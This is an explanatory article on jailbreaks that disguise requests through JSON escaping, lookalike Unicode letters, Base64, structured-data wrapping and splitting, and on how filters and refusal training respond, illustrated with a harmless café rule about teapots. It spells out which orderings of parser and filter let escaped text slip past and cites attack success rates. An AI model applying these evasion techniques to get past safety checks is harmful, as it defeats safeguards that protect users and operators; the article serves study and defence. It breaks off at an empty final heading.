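# Jailbreaks that disguise or split a request: JSON escaping, Unicode junk and fragmentation

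## How a request is checked on its way through an AI system

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to answer a request that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Many jailbreaks rely on argument or pretence, such as an invented emergency or a character for the model to play. Others change only how the request is written. The user spells the words in a computer notation, scatters odd or invisible characters through them, or supplies them in pieces for the model to join. A change like this, which keeps the meaning recoverable, is a *mutation*.

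Mutations can work because a request to a commercial AI system passes through several checks that process text in different ways. In a September 2026 account of preparing its model Astra for release, OpenAI lists three layers: refusals trained into the model, separate classifiers around it, and detection of abuse afterward. A mutation has to get past the checks and still leave the model able to understand the request.

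A harmless rule makes the path easier to follow. Suppose a chain of cafés runs a chat assistant that must not discuss teapots, and a customer asks how to clean one. The customer could write the forbidden word in any of these ways:

- escaped: `\u0074\u0065\u0061\u0070\u006f\u0074`
- padded with junk characters: `t#e#a#p#o#t`
- split: `"tea" + "pot"`

### From the keyboard to tokens

A computer stores each typed character as a number. Unicode, the worldwide standard for written characters, assigns these numbers, which are called code points. They are usually written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits (base 16, in which the letters A to F stand for ten to fifteen), so t is U+0074 and e is U+0065. Software compares characters by their code points, not their appearance. The Cyrillic letter е looks like the Latin e on most screens, but its code point is U+0435, so a plain search for "teapot"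 will not find the word when it is spelled with the Cyrillic letter.

In JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, a character can be written as an escape sequence containing its Unicode number. The letter t, for example, becomes `\u0074`. A six-letter word written this way takes up 36 characters.

Before a language model processes any of this text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. One tokeniser may keep "teapot" whole while another splits it into "tea" and "pot". The escaped form usually breaks into many more tokens, mostly short runs of digits, letters and punctuation. These two steps determine what the later checks receive, but neither step blocks anything. A filter that is a small language model often has its own tokeniser, so the filter and the main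 model may receive the same sentence split differently.

### The input filter

The first check that can block the request is the input filter, a separate program or model that reads it. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a design for a fast input filter, describes this screening as happening before the main model starts to process the prompt.

The simplest input filter is a list of forbidden patterns. The café would need only one, the word "teapot". This filter would stop the plain question but miss all three mutated spellings, because none of them contains the six letters in a row. It would also miss the paraphrase "the pot you brew tea in". Many filters are therefore classifiers, models that learn from labelled examples to sort texts into categories such as "allowed" and "forbidden", and can catch paraphrases that no word list anticipates.

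Developers can also chain the two kinds. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a filter with three stages: pattern rules that run in under a millisecond, a small classifier on an ordinary processor, and a larger model on a graphics processor. Each stage can block a prompt, allow it, or escalate it to the next stage. The large model handles only the prompts that the small classifier cannot settle with confidence. The paper also gives a reason for combining different kinds of classifier: on one of its test sets, only 23% of the errors made by a simple statistical classifier and a neural network fell on the same prompts.

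Filters also differ in how much of a conversation they check at once. A per-message filter checks each message on its own. If the café's customer sends "tea" in one message and "pot" in the next, such a filter checks two harmless words separately and never checks the combined word "teapot".

If the input filter blocks a request, the main model never receives it, and the application behind the chat window gets a signal instead. On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, a block appears either as an error or as a response that gives "content_filter" as its reason for ending, according to Microsoft.

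### The model and its refusal training

If a request gets through, the model reads it along with the earlier messages and usually a *system prompt*, the standing instructions written by the application's developer. These might include the café's rule about teapots. For requests that are dangerous in any application, developers also rely on refusal training, which teaches the model to decline them.

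A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes how developers curb harmful outputs after a model's initial training on huge amounts of raw text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a smaller set of ideal answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. If people prefer refusals to harmful requests, the model learns to refuse them.

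At this step, the network that would write the answer also checks the request, and it reads the whole conversation. It can use any ability it has to decode an escaped or split word when deciding whether to refuse. But it can understand a disguised request and still not refuse it because, according to NIST, encoded text can fall outside the distribution of the safety training and remain comprehensible to the model. Refusal is a learned tendency and the model has no separate mechanism for blocking forbidden topics, so it blocks a request only by writing "I can't help with that" instead of an answer.

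### The output filter

The output filter checks the model's answer. This gives the system a second chance to catch a disguised request, because the model often answers one in ordinary prose. If it explains in plain English how to descale a teapot, even the café's one-word list will produce a match. To get past this check, the customer needs the answer to be disguised too.

Microsoft says that Azure OpenAI runs both the prompt and the completion (the model's answer) through a set of classification models that check for particular categories of harmful content. Anthropic used a similar design for its first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) system, with one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The input classifier can also block requests designed to get around the output classifier.

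Chat systems usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, which complicates the output check. A filter that waited for the complete answer would delay all of it. Microsoft says that Azure OpenAI sends a streamed answer in segments until the service detects content in a blocked category, by which point the user may already have the opening segments. The output classifier in Anthropic's system also checks the answer as it is streamed.

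An answer can also look harmless when a filter checks it alone. "Rinse it with vinegar and leave it to dry" breaks the café's rule only if "it" is a teapot, and that is clear only from the question. Exchange classifiers address this by checking the answer together with the conversation that produced it.

Some checks happen after the system has sent its answer. NIST describes logging user activity, which lets an operator identify attempted attacks, ban the users responsible or fix the weakness. Logging can limit what an attacker does next, but it cannot withdraw an answer already sent.

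### Mutation, role-play and prompt injection

Different attacks defeat the checks in different ways, so it matters which attack a study measured. NIST sorts manual jailbreaks into two families by what they exploit. Attacks that use competing objectives set the model's training to follow instructions against its safety training. They include role-play, telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure", and forbidding it to refuse. Attacks that use mismatched generalisation put the request into a form that the model can understand but that its safety training did not cover. These include encodings such as base64, character substitutions, and splitting sensitive words into substrings.

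Mutations fall in the second family, in which NIST also includes translation into a less common language and synonyms such as "pilfer" for "steal". Translation and synonyms replace the words themselves, whereas a mutation in the narrower sense leaves them recoverable letter by letter.

Role-play and escaping differ in how they affect the input filter. If a customer asks the assistant to play a retired potter reminiscing about teapots, the filter's one-word list catches the request because "teapot" appears in plain letters. Role-play is meant to make the model more likely to answer, whereas escaping "teapot" only removes the plain spelling that the filter looks for. Escaping succeeds only if the model decodes the word and then fails to refuse. An attacker can use both methods at once.

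Prompt injection is a different threat from jailbreaking, although the same products often guard against both. In a jailbreak the user wants the forbidden answer, whereas in a prompt injection text from a third party takes over the model, and the user is often the victim. For example, the café's customer might ask the assistant to summarise a web page about coffee that contains a line telling any AI that reads it to recommend a particular teapot shop. The customer asked for nothing forbidden and may never find out why the assistant recommended the shop. NIST traces the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands that someone has typed into a form.

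Sources define prompt injection differently. NIST calls the third-party case *indirect* prompt injection, and calls it *direct* when the user's own text overrides the developer's instructions. The documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a small open filter, defines prompt injection as exploiting untrusted data from "third parties and users". The filter gives injections and jailbreaks the same label, "malicious".

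In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six filters using 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreak prompts. They found that disguised text often got past the filters, at rates that varied with the filter and the kind of attack. A filter's score on injections is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects jailbreaks.

A filter's purpose matters as much as its test set. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the filter flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful. It isn't designed to catch a plain question about a banned topic. If it passes an escaped question about teapots with no override attempt, it has worked as designed, and the café would need a topic filter as well.

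### False positives and the price of a check

A filter can fail by passing a request it should have blocked or by blocking a legitimate one, which is called a false positive. The café's word list would produce a false positive if a student asked about the Teapot Dome affair, an American bribery scandal of the 1920s involving an oil field.

Real filters make the same kind of mistake. *COGNIT-Guard* reports a test on legitimate legal and compliance questions that contained risky keywords, such as whether posting radical slogans on a foreign platform is a crime. A classifier not tuned for the task wrongly flagged 85 of the 238 questions, or 35.7%. These were hard cases, so the figure does not describe ordinary traffic. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a question on a Microsoft forum, a developer posting as dw-eastwind (2026) complained that a routine product query in a purchasing system for industrial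 safety equipment had returned a content-filter error.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which the filter blocks a request. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. On Meta's private English benchmark, with the threshold set so that 1% of harmless prompts were wrongly flagged, the larger version of Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks and the smaller one 88.7%.

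Attacks are rare, so a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of innocent requests will block far more of them than attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, to take an illustrative figure, a million requests would contain 100 attacks. The larger filter would catch 97 or 98 of them if its benchmark scores held, but it would also block about 10,000 innocent requests, roughly a hundred for every attack stopped. Operators of large services therefore aim for a rate well below 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first system refused 0.38% of production traffic (3,800 queries per million) and that its newest flagged 0.05% (500 per million). Both figures include any requests that the system was right to refuse, so the false positive rate is lower by an unknown amount.

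A filter's computing needs add up because it runs on every request, and often on every answer, although nearly all of them are harmless. Anthropic's first system added 23% to the computing needed, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its viability. In their newest design, a first stage that uses very little computing checks everything and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more.

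Users also notice delay. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of filter calls. In its tests, at loads of 5 to 50 queries a second, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds. To reduce the work per call, the design limits input length and has the filter write a single token, allow or block. About 93% of the filter's input is a fixed preamble whose processing the system can reuse across calls.

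Llama Prompt Guard 2 shows how small a filter can be under such limits. Meta offers it in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, the numbers set during training. The generative safety models that *COGNIT-Guard* describes as slower have 7 to 70 billion, about 80 to 800 times as many as the larger Prompt Guard. On a data-centre graphics processor, the small version takes 19.3 milliseconds and the large one 92.4 to classify a full input of 512 tokens, which is a little under 400 English words by a common rule of thumb. For longer inputs, Meta advises developers to split the text into segments and scan them in parallel. A prompt of 5,000 tokens becomes ten segments, and the filter scores each one separately.

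## Why a model can understand disguised text and still not refuse it

Suppose a customer's escaped question about teapots has passed the café's input filter. To follow the rule, the model must work out what the text says, recognise that it concerns teapots, and decline to answer. Models learn these skills at different stages and from different material, so a model can have one without the others.

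### Reading extends further than refusing

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced the problem to the two main stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection that includes program code, log files and data in computer notations as well as ordinary prose. A large model therefore learns to read many notations that nobody set out to teach it. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer and less varied examples, so a model can learn to read a format without being trained on any refusals in it.

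Wei and colleagues call this *mismatched generalization*, which is also NIST's name for the family of jailbreaks that includes encodings. A learned behaviour generalises when the model extends it to inputs that were absent from training. Refusal generalises to some extent. A model that has learned to decline "How do I clean a teapot?" will probably also decline a rephrased version, and perhaps a French one. But the ability to read generalises further, so the model can understand a forbidden request in a form it hasn't learned to refuse, and it treats that request like any other instruction.

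Their other cause of jailbreaks, *competing objectives*, is the conflict between instruction-following and safety training that role-play attacks exploit. Pretraining can add to the conflict. If a user tells the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely!", a refusal becomes unlikely once the model has written that word, because refusals rarely follow such openings in the text the model learned from.

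Both causes were hypotheses. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the training data of the models that Wei and colleagues tested, so the researchers could not check which formats the refusal training covered. They tested the hypotheses indirectly by predicting which kinds of prompt would succeed and trying them.

### The Base64 tests of 2023

Wei and colleagues' main example of mismatched generalization is Base64, which programs use to send arbitrary data through channels built for text. It turns every three bytes into four characters, so "teapot" becomes `dGVhcG90`. A large model's pretraining data will contain plenty of Base64, but they thought it unlikely that refusal training had included requests written in it.

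The researchers assembled 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke its models. In April and May 2023 they sent the requests in several forms to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They labelled each response as a refusal, a harmful answer on the right topic, or unclear, which included responses that misunderstood the request. The labels don't reflect whether a harmful answer was accurate or useful.

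The table shows how many of the 32 requests got a harmful answer, calculated from the fractions Wei and colleagues report.

| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Question in Base64, answer in plain text | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Question in plain text, answer in Base64 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Question in Base64 with no instructions | 5 | 1 | 0 |
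| Question and answer both in Base64 | 11 | 12 | 1 |

Encoding only the question isolates the effect of the disguise, and that effect was small. GPT-4 refused 28 of the 32 encoded questions, and in one published example it decoded a request about laundering money and wrote it out before declining. Its refusal training evidently worked on Base64 requests to a considerable extent.

Encoding only the answer, with the request left in plain text, isolates the effect of an unusual output format. This also made little difference. The models did not need to be told that the request was encoded, since sending the encoded question alone drew slightly more harmful answers than sending it with instructions.

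The large jump came from encoding both. Wei and colleagues attribute it to the way a model writes one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it, so the part of the answer already written influences whether a refusal follows. They note that instructions to begin with "Absolutely!" exploit the same property. Their most successful Base64 test therefore probably combined both of their causes, which makes its result of 11 or 12 out of 32 weaker evidence for mismatched generalization alone than it appears.

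Wei and colleagues also conclude that encoding the question matters more than encoding the answer, but their counts don't support this. On each of the stronger models, the counts for the two forms differ by one request, and in opposite directions.

### Later tests on small open models

These results are more than three years old, and developers have long since replaced the models tested. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) reports very different results from the same kind of test on five small models that anyone can download. The models have 3 to 9 billion parameters and were released between 2023 and 2025. Maddula gave each model 300 harmful requests in plain text and in six altered forms, including Base64 with an instruction to decode and follow it.

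The plain requests drew harmful answers 22.9% of the time, most of them from one model, Mistral 7B. In Base64, the rate fell to 0.13%, or 2 responses out of 1,500. Someone who counted only harmful answers would conclude that encoding had made the models much safer.

Maddula avoided that conclusion by sorting the responses into four groups: harmful answers, safe responses, failures of comprehension, and responses too garbled or empty to classify. With Base64, 65.6% of responses were failures of comprehension. These often included a claim to have decoded the text, followed by an answer to a different question. Mistral 7B responded to a request about breaking into a Wi-Fi network with instructions for folding a paper aeroplane, and Gemma 3 4B responded to one about manufacturing chemicals with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party. Of the 343 requests that got a harmful answer in plain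 text, 299 led to a failure of comprehension in Base64 and only 34 to a safe response.

The exact share is uncertain. An AI judge assigned most of the labels, and a person who checked 25 of the hardest cases agreed with it on only 15. The judge labeled responses as comprehension failures more often than the person did. Maddula also ran compressed versions of the models, which may be worse at reading encoded text than the originals.

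Somewhat larger models read Base64 better. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) sent 150 harmful requests in Base64 to two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a harmless reply, to 1, for full and specific help. The smaller model averaged 0.139 and the larger 0.112. In their separate test with requests in plain English, the scores were 0.088 and 0.095. Base64 therefore raised the smaller model's score a little, while the difference for the larger model was within the variation between runs.

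All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026. Maddula warns that the results may not extend to frontier models and leaves testing them to future work. GPT-4 could already follow Base64 instructions in 2023, so its successors are unlikely to be protected, as the small models were, by failing to understand the disguised text.

### Refusing the format instead of the request

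A refusal can also be misleading. If the café's assistant declines an escaped question about teapots, it may have decoded the word and applied the rule, or it may decline anything that looks encoded. To tell which, the test must also include harmless questions in the same encoding, such as questions about coffee.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. In one condition, they replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic е, and put the result in a template with a note that the text was encoded. The models decoded between 88% and 98% of this text correctly.

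Zhang and colleagues measure how well refusals track harm using the *harm gap*, which is a model's refusal rate on harmful requests minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. In plain text, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 82 percentage points. With lookalike letters, it refused 99% of both, and the gap disappeared. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones in the same encoding, a gap of 61 points. If only harmful requests had been tested, Llama would have looked safer than Qwen.

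The template caused most of Llama's loss in accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues put unaltered text inside it, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests. Qwen refused only 12% of them, and lost accuracy only when the letters changed too.

These refusals also cast doubt on some of Maddula's safe responses. Llama 3.1 8B refused or otherwise safely handled about 73% of the Base64 requests in that test, yet both Orgad and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found that it could not decode Base64. Maddula counted any short refusal as a safe response and acknowledges that such a refusal doesn't show that the model understood the request. Llama probably refused many of the requests because of their format.

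Llama still refused requests in an unfamiliar format, but it could no longer distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones. The simplest version of mismatched generalization predicts the opposite mistake, in which the model reads the format and complies.

More training can improve that ability without closing the gap between plain and disguised text. Zhang and colleagues tested three successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published the training recipe and the intermediate versions. The first version had learned from example answers, the second also from comparisons between better and worse answers, and the third also from tasks whose solutions a program can check. From the first version to the third, the harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points with lookalike letters, so the difference between the two barely changed, from 35 points to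 34.

### Does a more capable model face more risk?

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not solve the problem and may make it worse. A model cannot follow a harmful request in a format it cannot read, so each new format it learns to read adds to what its refusal training has to cover.

Their comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 fits this argument. With both question and answer in Base64, 29 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 32 responses were unclear, and it also failed a harmless control question in the same format. GPT-4 answered the control question correctly and gave 11 harmful answers. GPT-4 struggled with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, but Wei and colleagues suggested that a successor might learn to follow it. In one of their ROT13 examples, the model misread a request for websites selling unlicensed guns and listed sites offering fonts.

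Research on ciphers and combined techniques is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which enciphered chats got past the safety training of leading models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that techniques that fail separately can succeed together.

Capability can also help the defence. Once a model has decoded a request accurately, it has the same meaning to judge as if the request had arrived in plain text. GPT-4's response to the money-laundering request is an example, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b provides some newer evidence. Maddula tested it on *leetspeak*, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, as in `734p07` for "teapot". It failed to understand 4% of the requests, compared with 36% for the five smaller models, and it handled 94% safely. Harmful answers rose only from 3 to 5 out of 300. (The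 Base64 part of the test gives no information about this model, because the settings used for the run left all 300 of its outputs empty.)

Neither set of evidence is strong. The comparison of the two GPT models shows that a model must be able to decode the request for this kind of jailbreak to work, but it used only 32 requests and models from 2023. The gpt-oss-20b result covers a mild mutation, and that model differs from the smaller ones in training as well as ability. Training clearly matters apart from size, since the harm gap with lookalike letters was 0 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 61 points for Qwen2.5 7B, which is about the same size.

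The two arguments are compatible if they apply to different formats. Caution is of no use for a notation that a model cannot read, and a model can apply its ordinary judgement to one that it reads fluently. The riskiest formats would then be those that a model has recently learned to follow but does not yet handle like plain text. These formats would change as models improve. None of these studies followed one series of models closely enough to test this.

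### Failing to notice harm, or noticing it and answering anyway

When a model decodes a harmful request and answers it, the model may not have represented the decoded request as harmful, or it may have done so without producing the usual refusal. The answer looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart researchers have to examine the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text.

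Experiments on plain requests show that recognising harm and refusing are separable. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) took the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, and called this pattern a "harmfulness direction". Adding it to the model's activity on a harmless instruction could make the model refuse, and so could adding a separate "refusal direction". But in another task, devised for the paper, the two directions pushed the model towards opposite behaviour, which would not happen if they represented the same thing.

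A model can detect that a request is harmful and still comply with it. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) covers 14 models, including two that other developers had altered to remove their refusals. These two complied with 100% and 97% of harmful requests, even though their internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests clearly enough to pass the study's threshold for intact safety training. This evidence is direct, but it comes from deliberately altered models and requests in plain text.

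Orgad and colleagues extended this kind of research to encoded requests. They disabled models' refusals, collected the harmful answers, and estimated how much each weight, or parameter, contributed to producing them. They then set the most important weights to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed roughly one weight in every 100,000 to 200,000. Afterwards the models could still identify harmful requests and explain the danger, but they produced far less harmful content, even when the researchers also prevented them from refusing.

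The deletion had a similar effect on requests in Base64. The share of answers scoring above 0.3 for harmfulness fell from 20.9% to 2.0% for the smaller Qwen model and from 17.8% to 3.1% for the larger one. Orgad and colleagues had chosen the weights using requests in plain language, so the models seem to use much the same weights to produce a harmful answer whether or not the request is encoded, even though the encoding may prevent a refusal.

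The deletion also made the models refuse more requests in general, including some harmless questions about money. The Base64 scores do not show how much of the fall came from extra refusals and how much from a reduced ability to write harmful text, or whether the original models had recognized the encoded requests as harmful before answering them.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such a signal with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activity. They withdrew the result because they had trained the probe on some of the requests they later used to test it, so it could score well by recognising individual requests. They also found that a probe could beat chance using only the length of the text, because the harmful and harmless sets differed in length. They leave open whether the models lose the information about harm or merely fail to use it.

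To test whether a model recognises harm in encoded requests, researchers would need a model that reads an encoding and answers harmful requests in it. They would train a probe to detect an internal signal of harm on one set of requests and test it on others, with harmless requests of similar length in the same encoding as a control. If the signal is present when the model answers, a developer could monitor for it or train the model to act on it. If it is absent, the model would first have to learn to recognise harm in that kind of text.

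## JSON escaping and requests wrapped in structured formats

JSON escaping changes individual characters in a message, and ordinary software decodes them automatically. Whether escaping disguises anything depends on where in the system the decoding happens. Often, software removes the escapes before the text reaches either the filter or the model.

Another kind of jailbreak puts the request into a JSON structure without changing its letters. Researchers have tested this wrapping far more than JSON escaping.

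### Ninety-six ways to write "teapot"

The JSON standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), defines a string as a sequence of Unicode characters between quotation marks. A quotation mark inside the string would end it early, so it needs a backslash in front of it, as does a backslash. Control characters, such as line breaks, must also be escaped.

A writer may also escape any other character. The general form is a backslash, a lowercase u and four hexadecimal digits that give the code point. Code points above U+FFFF take two of these sequences in a row, so the teapot emoji, U+1FAD6, becomes `\uD83E\uDED6`. Escapes have everyday uses, such as passing accented letters safely through systems that handle only basic ones. Python's standard JSON library, for example, writes "café" as `caf\u00e9` by default.

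The JSON standard allows ordinary letters to be escaped. In "teapot", every letter except o has two spellings, the plain letter and the escape sequence. The letter o has three because its code point, U+006F, contains a hexadecimal letter, which the standard accepts in either case, so `o`, `\u006f` and `\u006F` are all valid. The short escape `\t` doesn't add a spelling for t, because it stands for a tab. The choices are independent, so the word has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 96 spellings.

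A JSON parser, the program that turns JSON text back into data, produces the same six letters from all 96 spellings. The number of spellings grows quickly with length. "How do I clean a teapot?" has 24 characters, counting spaces and the question mark. Eighteen of them have two spellings and six have three, so the sentence can be written in about 191 million ways.

Once a parser has decoded the text, the café's word list needs only the entry "teapot" instead of every escaped spelling, of which there are too many to list. Bray similarly notes that a program that compares strings without converting the escapes may treat two equal strings as different.

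### Where the decoding happens

Suppose the café's assistant runs on a server that receives each message as a JSON string. A customer who can program could bypass the chat window and send the server a message with every letter of "teapot" escaped. If the server parses the JSON before it runs the input filter, the filter receives the plain word and blocks the message as usual.

If the filter instead runs before the parser, for example in a separate security product that scans incoming traffic, it searches the raw JSON, doesn't find "teapot" and passes the message. The parser then decodes the message, and the model receives the plain word. This order suits the attacker best, because the escaping hides the word from the filter but the model doesn't have to decode it.

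Programmers knew about this mistake long before chat assistants existed. MITRE's *CWE-180*, a 2006 entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that check input before converting it to a standard form. In its example, a program accepts any file path that starts with `/safe_dir/`. The path `/safe_dir/../` passes the check, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so it leads out of the permitted folder. The remedy is to decode the input first and then check the result. Unicode normalisation is based on the same rule.

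The filter and the application also need to decode the text the same way. According to Bray, when a JSON object repeats a field name, many parsers report only the last value, while others report every value or an error. A filter with its own parser could therefore check one value while the application passes another to the model. It is safer to give the filter exactly the string that the model will receive.

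Even that doesn't help if the escapes are part of the message itself. A customer can simply type these 36 characters into the chat window:

`\u0074\u0065\u0061\u0070\u006f\u0074`

The chat program has to put this text into a JSON string, and because every backslash needs an escape, it sends this instead:

`\\u0074\\u0065\\u0061\\u0070\\u006f\\u0074`

The server's parser turns each pair of backslashes back into one and stops. This is correct, because the customer's message did consist of backslashes, letters and digits. The filter and the model both receive the 36 characters the customer typed. Someone who writes the raw JSON by hand can get the same result by escaping the word twice.

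| What happens to the message | Filter receives | Model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped once, parser runs before the filter | teapot | teapot |
| Escaped once, filter runs before the parser | escape sequences | teapot |
| Escaped twice, or typed into the chat window as escapes | escape sequences | escape sequences |

In the last case, the model itself has to decode the word. It may be able to because program files in its training data contain many escape sequences. Escapes may also be easier to read than Base64 because each letter keeps its own fixed code.

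MITRE warns against decoding the same input twice, because the second decoding can introduce dangerous text after the check. It can also corrupt innocent messages. If a student asks why her file contains `caf\u00e9`, a second decoding would change her question to why it contains "café".

The server could avoid this problem by decoding a separate copy for the filter and leaving the model's copy unchanged. The café's word list would then catch the escaped "teapot", but only because the developer had thought of JSON escapes. In ordinary software, programmers choose which decoders will run, so they know what form the text will be in when the program uses it. A language model, however, can decode any notation it learned in training, and nobody has a complete list of those notations.

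### Wrapping a request without changing its letters

A customer could also turn the question about teapots into a JSON object, which is a set of named fields:

`{"item": "teapot", "task": "cleaning instructions"}`

Wrapping leaves the word in plain letters, so the café's word list still catches it. The method targets checks that depend on more than single words. When a request looks like data, a classifier trained mostly on ordinary sentences may misjudge it, and the model may treat it as a programming task.

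Researchers disagree about how to classify this technique. *JailBound* (2026), a framework for testing models with jailbreaks, puts requests translated into code or structured data in their own class and says they succeed because models are often less guarded in programming contexts. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) places instructions hidden in JSON fields in a broad family of encoding and obfuscation, along with misspellings and Base64.

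*StructuralSleight* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing wrapping alone. It put 520 harmful requests into 12 structures, including JSON, tables and flowcharts, without encoding the words, and sent them to six models. The attack success rate is the share of responses that GPT-4o judged to break ethical, legal or safety guidelines.

With JSON, the rate was 59.6% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the OpenAI models in the test. It was at most 5.4% on the other five, and Claude 3 Opus gave no harmful answers. With XML, another data format, the rate was 21.4% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1% on the others. Some other structures worked better, but their highest rate on any model except GPT-3.5 Turbo was 37.7%.

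Li and colleagues attribute the limited success to the harmful words staying visible, which makes them easier to detect. The result they emphasise most, 94.6% on GPT-4o, comes from a test that also encoded the words, so it doesn't show the effect of wrapping alone.

The small differences between models also mean little. On 520 responses chosen to be difficult, the judge matched human labels 87.5% of the time. An error rate anywhere near 12.5% could easily account for a gap like the one between 0.8% for JSON on GPT-4 and 1.7% on Llama 3 70B.

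### What happens when the wording changes too

A year later, *StructTransform* (Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher rates. The researchers had another language model rewrite 159 harmful requests in JSON, SQL (a language for querying databases) and other formal notations. They made up to ten attempts per request and counted the request as a success if a judge model rated any answer harmful and relevant.

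| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, one attempt | 7.5% | 0.6% | 7.5% |
| Rewritten in JSON, up to ten attempts | 62.3% | 17.0% | 78.6% |
| Rewritten in SQL, up to ten attempts | 96.2% | 88.7% | 76.7% |

The extra attempts make the formats look more effective compared with plain text. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success for about 18% of requests, close to the JSON figure for Claude. But luck on repeated attempts doesn't fully explain that figure, because the successful JSON requests on Claude took 2.7 attempts on average, and equal odds on every attempt would have given an average above five. A minority of the requests were probably easy to get through and the rest were hard.

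On GPT-4o, JSON succeeded with 5.4% of requests in Li and colleagues' test and 62.3% in Yoosuf and colleagues' test. The two studies used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, and any of these could have contributed to the difference, as could the way Yoosuf and colleagues rewrote the requests. They explain that the rewriting spreads a sentence's subject, verb and object across nested fields, so the wording changes along with the format, and their figures reflect both changes.

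Claude refused 81% of the JSON prompts but only 8% of the SQL ones, a difference that is harder to explain. Yoosuf and colleagues suggest that JSON already appeared in collections of known jailbreaks, so safety training had probably covered it. They conclude that training on one format doesn't necessarily carry over to another, as mismatched generalization predicts, but they could not check Claude's training data.

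The study's results for other notations allow another explanation. Requests written in YAML, XML and Protocol Buffers, which describe data as JSON does, succeeded against Claude 13% to 28% of the time. Those written in Cypher, a query language like SQL, succeeded 82% of the time. A query is a request for results, and models may respond to that more readily than to a description of data, regardless of which formats their safety training included. The study doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

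The refusal rates also cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether Claude refused the JSON prompts because they were harmful or because of their format.

The newest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. It resisted attacks better than the other models, but a series of attacks, most of which combined a structured format with other disguises, still succeeded with 78% of requests. Developers have since replaced all the commercial models in both studies, so none of these percentages describes the leading systems of 2026.

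### Newer evidence on structured requests

Later work gives only indirect evidence. Giarrusso and colleagues asked 48 master's students to spend two hours each trying to jailbreak Minerva 7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Attacks from the encoding and obfuscation family succeeded in 13 of 139 conversations (9.4%), the lowest rate of the seven families. When students used no technique, they succeeded in 7 of 110 conversations (6.4%).

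With so few successes, that difference could be chance. The family, as Giarrusso and colleagues define it, also includes paraphrases and translations into less common languages, so the figure doesn't measure JSON alone. The students' tasks ranged from eliciting dangerous information to making the model reveal a hidden word, so the rate is hard to compare with those of the earlier studies.

*DoubtProbe* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks, is an example of how a filter might catch a wrapped request. It converts the request into an intermediate form, reconstructs the request from that form and compares the result with the original. A separate check looks for harmful meaning.

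In one reported case, the harmful goal was inside a code-completion task. The check on meaning, used alone, treated the request as an ordinary programming job and let it through. The full system blocked it because the reconstruction didn't match the original, having lost the blocks of code and kept only a general description of the task. This is a single case, and an innocent programming request might lose its code in the same way and be blocked by mistake. The method would be useful to a programming assistant only if such mistakes were rare.

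### The missing test of escaping alone

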